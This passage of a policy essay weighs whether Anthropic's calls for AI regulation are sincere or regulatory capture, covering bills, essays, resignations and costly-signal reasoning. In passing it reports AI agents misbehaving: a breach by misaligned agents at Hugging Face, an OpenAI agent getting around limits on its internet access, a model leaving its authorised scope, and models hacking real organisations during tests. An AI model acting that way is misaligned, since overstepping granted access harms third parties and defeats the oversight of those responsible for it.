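Sacks began attacking Anthropic's motives well before Amodei called for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an account that favours Sacks, starts with a May 2025 episode of the *All-In* podcast. Sacks said that loss of control and widespread unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda.

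In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of the systems he was helping to build.

In a reply published on 21 October 2025, Amodei said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument about customers is not very strong, because Anthropic could value start-ups that build products on its Claude models and still prefer that none of them train a competing model. The exemption is better evidence, since anyone can check the text of the law.

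In August 2026 the dispute turned to a proposed body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks said Amodei and Hassabis both supported it. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China moved ahead. He also said it would result in "pure regulatory capture".

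These two objections are hard to reconcile. A queue for frontier models would mostly delay the companies that release them, including Anthropic and Google. Amodei and Hassabis could gain a competitive advantage only if the queue also delayed smaller developers or if their own companies got through it faster. Much of the argument over capture therefore depends on which companies a law would cover.

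### The essays of September and November

Amodei (2026) expected suspicion when he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noting that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He said he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

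His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

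Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read this as a promise that the leading companies will keep their lead. It could also be a practical remark, since a company is unlikely to join a slowdown if it would lose customers to competitors.

Sacks asked why AI companies would need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The usual answer is from game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each thinks that slowing down alone would be the worst outcome. Each will keep racing and ask for a law that binds both. Amodei also noted that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support. However, a company that only wanted to protect its lead would ask for the same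 law, so we can infer little about a company's motive from the request.

On 30 November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on Amodei's follow-up essay. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which go further than the transparency laws that some states have passed. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones.

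Other parts of the essay are harder to reconcile with a wish for weak rules. The AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

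Critics disagree about why Anthropic would benefit from slowing down. In September, Dave Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. But when the second essay appeared, *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a commentary in the South Korean newspaper OhmyNews, suggested that Amodei wanted a slowdown because Google was catching up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

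If AI greatly speeds up research, the company with the best model would lose the most from the proposed waiting period, because it could not use that model for two or three months. A company that has just fallen behind would gain, because its competitor could not immediately use the better model to pull further ahead. Each accusation could have been right when it was made. But if critics would suspect Anthropic whether it was ahead or behind, their suspicion cannot rest on its position in the race.

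Some objections apply whether or not Amodei is sincere. Karpf granted that his concern might be genuine, but did not want him to have so much power over the outcome. Timothy Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) supported regulation but opposed leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

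Le Pogam also argued that regulating frontier companies would let the established ones write the rules and "close the club behind them". An exemption for small companies only partly answers this objection. A start-up that grew past a $500 million revenue threshold would take on new costs just as it was becoming a serious competitor. Legislators could reduce that problem by phasing in the duties.

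### The stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Hot Air puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Critics who already saw the warnings as advertising took the timing as further proof.

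The second essay came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold these shares. It could still have increased the value of the shares that founders and employees kept, or made it easier to raise money later. Tech Trenches reports that the share price rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. But MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of Amodei's proposals.

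The September essay is more open to suspicion because Anthropic was preparing the sale when Amodei wrote it. But in the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. It also disclosed a delay in training its next model.

Trump has asked whether any industry ever sought rules that would bankrupt it. Probably none has, but companies often seek rules they expect to survive, as Yandle's examples show. Nothing proposed in Amodei's two essays would obviously bankrupt Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether the company supports rules that would hurt it at least as much as they hurt its competitors, but several state bills provide evidence on this.

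### Company positions on state bills

The main state bills applied only to the largest developers. The bills measured a model's size partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (FLOPs). The table covers the three bills on which the companies' public positions are best known.

| Bill | Which developers it covered | Support | Opposition or requests for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
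| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, with a lower limit for modified models | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (law since 2025) | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic endorsed it; Meta later called it a positive step | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead; Andreessen Horowitz criticised it |
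| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | At first, those that had spent more than $100 million on training; after amendments, roughly the same group as SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic, by the time of signing | Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta |

Large AI companies do not welcome every rule they could afford to follow. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the few companies big enough to fall under SB 1047, and all three opposed it. This is not strong evidence that they never seek regulatory capture, because the bill exempted most of their smaller competitors, and a company interested only in profit would oppose a law that raised its costs without weakening its competitors. But anyone who claims that the large companies were behind SB 1047 has to explain why they opposed it.

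In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed new regulator from the bill and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions, which weakened a bill that would have regulated Anthropic. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain. His letter gave some support to a bill that Anthropic's largest competitors opposed.

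Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was clearer but required less sacrifice. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already published such a framework. A sincere company would support a law that made competitors do the same, but so would a selfish one, since its competitors would have to do work that it had already done.

In June 2025 Clark expressed concern that the RAISE Act was too broad and might harm smaller companies, even though its $100 million threshold excluded almost all of them. If Anthropic aimed to burden start-ups, it was odd for one of its founders to object on their behalf. He may have wanted to weaken a law that would apply to Anthropic, which would fit the self-protective kind of capture.

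Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with who would check AI systems. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have allowed state-approved private bodies to certify developers who applied, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill was limited to large AI developers. SB 813 would have appealed to companies of any size that were worried about lawsuits, so support for it would be better evidence of self-protection than of an attempt to keep out competitors.

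Illinois's SB 315 also regulates frontier AI. Along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it became part of the dispute over a federal bill that Anthropic wrote.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state laws to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. Anthropic also proposed fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Such fines would be much larger for Anthropic than for a start-up, unlike the fixed costs in the classic theory of capture.

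On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill was less strict than Amodei's public statements had suggested. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could stop a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to act, and no other federal agency could halt a model by itself.

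In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Anthropic's version set no licensing standards for outside evaluators and gave the Commerce Department no power to update the rules. It would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

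Critics of regulation attacked the same draft for reaching too far. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks objected to the draft's definition of a frontier model, which began at 10²⁵ operations. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

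The draft's limit is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. OhmyNews estimates that models such as Claude and Gemini now take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the draft's limit. If the computing power that a start-up can afford grows fourfold each year, one that trains with 10²⁴ operations today will pass the limit in less than two years. Sacks also warned that a start-up that modifies an open-weight model of that size would "presumably" have to follow all the rules.

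The threshold also has an innocent explanation. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. LawAI, a legal research organisation, defends thresholds as a way to keep regulation narrow, much like a speed limit, but says that legislators need to update them as technology changes. Updating them is difficult under a law that gives the regulator almost no power to write rules.

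Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a law can apply to many companies and still be easy on the largest ones. The draft would then combine the two kinds of capture. But some experts judged it less harshly. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" when other frontier companies had not. He agreed it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Those are also the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked, so even someone who cares about safety might want to limit them. Hashim, too, thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a hostile administration.

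Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's leaked draft bill. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's earlier proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said the damage threshold came from California law and that a court should guard against misuse of the power to stop a model. He also promised changes to the section that overrides state law. Stanciuc (2026) reported this promise four days after the leak, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

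The damage threshold looks especially high after the summer's attack on Hugging Face, which caused neither 50 serious injuries nor $1 billion in damage. Under the draft, that attack would not by itself have justified stopping OpenAI's model. A future attack might justify stopping a model, if the government could show in time that the attack was imminent.

Amodei's November essay, which calls for a federal floor, is much closer to Anthropic's June position than to the October draft. He may have been correcting a draft that did not reflect his views, or responding to bad publicity. Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were doing. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The next version of the bill should be a better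 guide to the company's aims than either essay, because it will contain what Anthropic is asking Congress to pass.

### Telling capture from sincerity

The table below compares Anthropic's actions with those expected of a company seeking an advantage and of a company that is sincerely worried.

| Issue | A company seeking an advantage | A sincerely worried company | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Extends costly rules to them | Exempts them unless their models are dangerous | Backed an exemption in SB 53, but chose a low threshold in its draft |
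| State laws | Replaces them with a weaker federal law | Keeps them until a stronger law exists | Wanted to keep them in June and November, but overrode several in its draft |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Makes it slow and difficult | Makes it fast enough to prevent harm | Called for the power in June, but required a court order in its draft |
| Lawsuits | Asks for protection | Accepts liability | Preserved state liability rules in its draft and opposed weakening them in November |
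| Federal regulation | Asks for it | Asks for it | Asked for it |

Anthropic's public statements are mostly consistent with sincerity, but self-protection better explains its private draft. The draft is more informative because Anthropic did not write it to impress the public. Even in the draft, the company did not ask for immunity from lawsuits, and it allowed a court to halt the internal use of a model, which a purely self-protective company would have had reason to avoid. The record does not support the claim that Anthropic's whole campaign is a plot against start-ups, but it does give legislators reason to read the company's bill more carefully than its essays.

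The dates of the warnings also count against the simplest version of the marketing charge, that company leaders invented the danger to sell their products. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety problems in 2016, about five years before he and others founded Anthropic. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But early warnings do not show that a particular bill is a good one, and a person can come to emphasise a sincere belief because it has become profitable.

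The opponents of regulation have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen Horowitz makes money by investing in start-ups. The firm is also a founding member of American Innovators Network, whose *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argues that compliance weighs most heavily on small companies with few lawyers, the mechanism Peltzman described. This argument is sound for a law that covers small developers, but much weaker for SB 53, whose heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

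Large companies can also benefit when no law passes. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections as part of a campaign against AI regulation, although it later got $25 million back. A senator who discounts Amodei's support for a bill because Anthropic might profit should also discount Meta's opposition, because Meta might profit from the bill's defeat.

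## Sacrifices, pauses and broken promises

A senator who discounts what both Anthropic and Meta say can still look at what people who issue a warning have given up. Economists call a sacrifice a costly signal if a sincere person would find it worth making and an insincere one would not. Michael Spence developed the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Employers in his model cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only able people will think it worth the effort, so employers can sensibly pay graduates more even if the course taught them nothing useful.

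### What a sacrifice has to cost

For an AI company, an act separates the sincere from the insincere under this condition:

value of the act to an insincere company < cost of the act < value of the act to a sincere company

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $200 million to any AI company because it attracts customers and staff. A sincerely worried company also values a lower risk of disaster at $300 million. A pause in training that achieves both is worth $200 million to the insincere company and $500 million to the sincere one. If the pause costs $100 million, both companies will pause, and observers cannot tell which is sincere. If it costs $400 million, only the sincere company will pause. If it costs $600 million, neither will, so refusing to pause does not prove that a company's worries are fake.

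The more a company gains by looking sincere, the more it must sacrifice to be convincing. If a reputation for caution is worth $450 million to a company about to sell shares, even an insincere company would pay $400 million for it. A pause just before a flotation is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the same pause when no share sale is planned.

The speaker also has to bear the loss personally, and outsiders have to be able to see it. Even then, a sacrifice is only evidence of what someone believes, and the belief may still be wrong.

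### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He was 75, had been thinking of retiring anyway, and had shared in the $44 million that Google paid for his start-up in 2013. He probably gave up little that he needed, so leaving did more to remove a conflict of interest than to prove that he would make sacrifices for his beliefs. Hinton also said that Google had acted very responsibly, which made it harder to attribute his warnings to a grudge.

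Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, risked much more when he left in April 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they already owned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The New York Times valued the shares at about $1.7 million.

After journalists revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo's refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because when he made the decision he expected to lose his shares. He was also little known at the time, so he could not count on fame to make up for the loss.

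### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

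Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees' shares vest, meaning that they own them outright, after six months. Coxon therefore never owned the Anthropic shares, although the headline said that he "gave up his equity". He gave up the chance to own some by staying another two months. They would have vested in early November, shortly before the company's record flotation, so the sacrifice was probably substantial, and someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited.

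Coxon told Mills that he would no longer gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still has shares in OpenAI, however. A warning that makes AI sound powerful might raise their value, while strict regulation would probably lower it, so it is unclear which way the shares would bias him.

Many news reports called Coxon a whistleblower, but he did not reveal a hidden document or incident. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. A listener can believe he is sincere and still want evidence for this forecast.

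People who still worked at Anthropic soon supported his claim about what his colleagues believed. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low but worried about future superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were. He said developers carried on because they had commercial incentives and believed their competitors were less responsible.

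### Who helped Coxon

Sacks argued that the resignation was orchestrated. *Follow the Power*, a commentary by amuseonx that mostly agrees with him, reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 pm, 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and that three AI policy advocates shared the post within 15 minutes. The timing of the story shows that someone had told the newspaper in advance, which is common for announcements. The advocates may have responded quickly because they had planned to, or because the field is small and people in it follow one another closely.

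On 24 September Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The firm does not list Coxon as a client, and neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

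Coxon had denied having such help. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, he replied, "Not at all". RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he told the Washington Post that, before posting his announcement, he had not worked with any organisation to promote it. He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread the post.

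The email does not contradict what Coxon told the Post, because it dates from the day after his announcement. His answer to Baier is harder to defend if the two sources are right, because Baier's question also covered the time after the announcement. But the firm may have started working with him only after the interview, or may have contacted programmes before he had agreed to anything. RedState treats the denial as false, but the published evidence does not establish that.

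Coxon gave up his shares whether or not a publicist helped him, so his sacrifice is still just as good a sign that he believes what he says. A misleading denial would matter more for claims that listeners can't check, such as his account of executives who sound calm in public and express fear in private. Hubinger's and Marks's statements make that account easier to believe without relying on Coxon.

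Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Alexander Muse, who wrote the amuseonx commentary, concedes that the fellowship and scholarship behind this suspicion "fit either story".

Despite the dispute, Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had both cited Coxon's testimony by the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills.

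### Other resignations and the employees' letter

Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, left with a warning earlier in 2026, before Coxon did. His resignation letter said that people there constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) reports that Joe Benton left the safety team in late August and explained two weeks later that he wanted to inform the public from outside the company.

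*Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, a post in the hostile newsletter armageddonprose, complains that such letters win easy praise because their writers rarely explain what they saw. This is a fair objection to treating the letters as evidence of danger, but a weaker one to the writers' sincerity, since they also gave up well-paid jobs. How much they gave up depends on their shares. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years before leaving and had presumably kept their vested shares.

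Employees who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" sacrificed less, because signing did not require them to give up their salary or shares. But they risked annoying their managers and losing influence or promotion. That risk was greater in July than it would have been two months later, when Amodei made a similar appeal under almost the same title and Altman agreed with him. A signature also counts for more if the signer's name and employer are public.

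Resigning can also harm people other than the person who resigns. A worried researcher who leaves may give up the chance to make a model safer, and someone less worried may take the job. Marks says he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his work will reduce the danger. Staying at an AI company is therefore not good evidence that a person's fears are insincere, although the salary makes staying convenient.

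### Pauses and a postponed flotation

Companies' sacrifices are harder to judge, because a company usually has several reasons for a decision. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI. In September it announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

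Each of these decisions slowed OpenAI down in a close race. But each followed misbehaviour by its own models, and even a company that cared only about money would hesitate to release a model that might break into a customer's computers. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took these faults seriously, but weaker evidence of whether it would slow down for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it or exposed it to lawsuits.

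OpenAI gave up much less by postponing its flotation. On 12 September Altman told Fortune that the company no longer planned to list its shares in 2026 because, with so much happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". But as Hindustan Times pointed out, OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before the following year. Altman's remark also put pressure on Anthropic, which was about to list.

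Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. These pauses came after its models had hacked real organisations during tests, so as evidence they have the same weakness. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a delay for safety from one caused by a chip shortage or disappointing results, but independent evaluators with access to internal records could.

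Hindustan Times argued that none of Amodei's September proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic, because its models were already capable enough for the businesses that provide most of its income, and a general pause might also slow the makers of cheap open-weight models. If so, asking for a slowdown sacrifices too little to show that Anthropic is sincere. Steps Anthropic took alone are better evidence, because they did not slow its competitors.

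### What Anthropic says it has given up

Amodei made this argument himself in October, after criticism from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and weaker safety commitments. Amodei responded with examples of actions from the past year that he said had helped safety and been commercially costly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the exchange. The table lists five of Amodei's examples, with reasons a company unconcerned about safety might have had for doing the same.

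| Act | Cost, according to Amodei | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | Avoids blame for attacks by users; pleases the large partners who got early access |
| Set strict filters on biological questions | Blocks legitimate biologists; competitors advertise looser filters | Avoids blame for a biological attack |
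| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | Short-term revenue | Makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy its models |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with business partners it depends on | Holds back Chinese competitors |
| Refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models | Could have seriously damaged the company's future | Appeals to employees and some customers |

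The delay of Mythos is the strongest of these examples. Anthropic could have sold the model widely while competitors had nothing as good, and a lead of a few months is long in this industry. Instead, it gave access to selected partners so that they could find and fix security flaws before such models became common. But outsiders have only Amodei's word for the length of the lead, and customers who had to wait bore part of the sacrifice.

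The dispute with the military is also hard to explain as a way to make money, and few companies would choose to fight the government for publicity. Anthropic was still in court with the Trump administration in November, according to The National, over the government's demand that it remove some restrictions on the models used by the Department of Defense.

thezvi agrees that these acts came at substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. Amodei accepted that anyone could suggest a hidden motive for each act. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, and admitted that the company could have handled three other matters better, including its leaked draft bill. He defended the change to its safety policy, which many of his critics consider the most important item on Calvin's list.

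### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the necessary safeguards (Exame, 2026). Keeping this promise could have meant stopping while its competitors carried on.

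The third version, from February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now says it will consider a delay if it is ahead of its competitors and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the change was not a U-turn. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. This is a serious argument, because if a careful company stops and careless ones do not, the world may get the same dangerous systems slightly later, from people who take fewer precautions.

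But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Its promise was valuable because it applied whatever they did, and anyone who joined the company or bought from it because of that promise had good reason to feel misled. A company that wanted flexibility could have said so from the beginning, although it would have earned less trust.

The new condition also makes a pause a weaker signal. According to Axios, as quoted by armageddonprose, Anthropic will delay development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A company with a large lead can stop for a while and still be first, so Anthropic now promises to pause mainly when it would sacrifice the least by doing so. It also decides for itself whether its lead is significant and whether the added risk is material.

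Some critics had not trusted the old policy either. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She thinks the company has dropped a "veneer of safety" that it used for marketing.

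Some safety advocates had doubts too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an earlier critique that called Anthropic's governance weak and opaque. It also accused the company of using hidden non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and of backing down only after the public outcry over OpenAI's similar practice, which Kokotajlo had resisted.

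### Why one broken promise outweighs several kept ones

Bayes' rule helps explain why Amodei's list did not settle the matter. Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be committed to safety or not. A committed company keeps 95% of its safety promises. An uncommitted one keeps 80%, because most are easy to keep. Each kept promise multiplies the odds of commitment by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and each broken one multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25. Eight kept promises raise the listener's belief from 50% to about 80%, and one broken promise brings it back to about 50%.

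Keeping promises that require sacrifice earns trust much faster. If an uncommitted company would keep such a promise only 30% of the time, keeping it multiplies the odds that the company is committed by about 3.2, and keeping two more than makes up for the broken one. Amodei was therefore right to answer with sacrifices instead of counting reports and announcements, which an uncommitted company could also produce.

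People may also react more strongly to bad news than this calculation justifies. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students how 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. Slovic suggested that failures are specific events that people notice, while safe operation goes on for years without any event to report. Likewise, there is no event to report when an AI model doesn't escape.

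A promise that turns out to be empty may hurt a company more than making no promise. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers and colleagues found that people judged someone who condemned a misdeed and then committed it more harshly than someone who directly lied about their own conduct. They explained that condemning others signals virtue, and that the hypocrite's signal is false. Participants did not think badly of people who condemned a misdeed but admitted to committing it themselves.

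Anthropic falls between these cases. It announced the change to its policy and says openly that it is racing to build technology it fears. But it had gained a reputation from its stricter promise, and kept that reputation for some time after dropping the promise.

Whether a company can regain trust depends partly on whether people think it deceived them. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner who at first kept it. Trust recovered when the partner then behaved well for several rounds, but never fully if he had also lied about his intentions. A promise to do better sped up recovery, but an apology did not help.

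*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that apologizing worked better than denying an accusation about competence, but worse when the accusation was about integrity. People accept that a competent person can make a mistake, but they take one dishonest act as a sign of dishonest character. Amodei's answer to Calvin largely follows this pattern, since he admitted poor handling and rejected the broader charge against the company. The experiments involved individuals and small stakes, so they are only a rough guide to how legislators will judge a large company over several years.

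### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short text called the MisAnthropic Statement. At least 80 people signed its charge that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center had also published the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed.

The statement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. The signatories say Anthropic warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its promises and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They end by asking readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

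Exame lists among the signatories the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want faster development. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed.

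Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories disagreed about almost everything else. An unlikely alliance can be persuasive, as can a speaker who argues against his own interest, but these people may have agreed to the same sentence for opposite reasons. Someone who fears superintelligence may call Anthropic unsafe because the company is building it, while an accelerationist may mainly object that Anthropic uses talk of safety to gain power. Their agreement is evidence that Anthropic's words and conduct do not match, but not that AI is dangerous or that any particular law is needed.

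Several signatories also risked little by signing. Babuschkin co-founded a competitor of Anthropic, and Verdon already opposed the company's politics. Signing the statement, which does not name its authors, would have been riskier for a safety organisation that relies on Anthropic's goodwill or on donors close to the company. Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but refused to sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. This is plausible, but he had an interest in suggesting that the statement had more support than its list of signatories showed.

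The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, another critic of Anthropic, told Gizmodo that he had not signed because he thought the statement was too strong. A reader could agree that Anthropic had weakened its policy and still think it safer than its competitors, because the statement does not compare them.

### How good the evidence was

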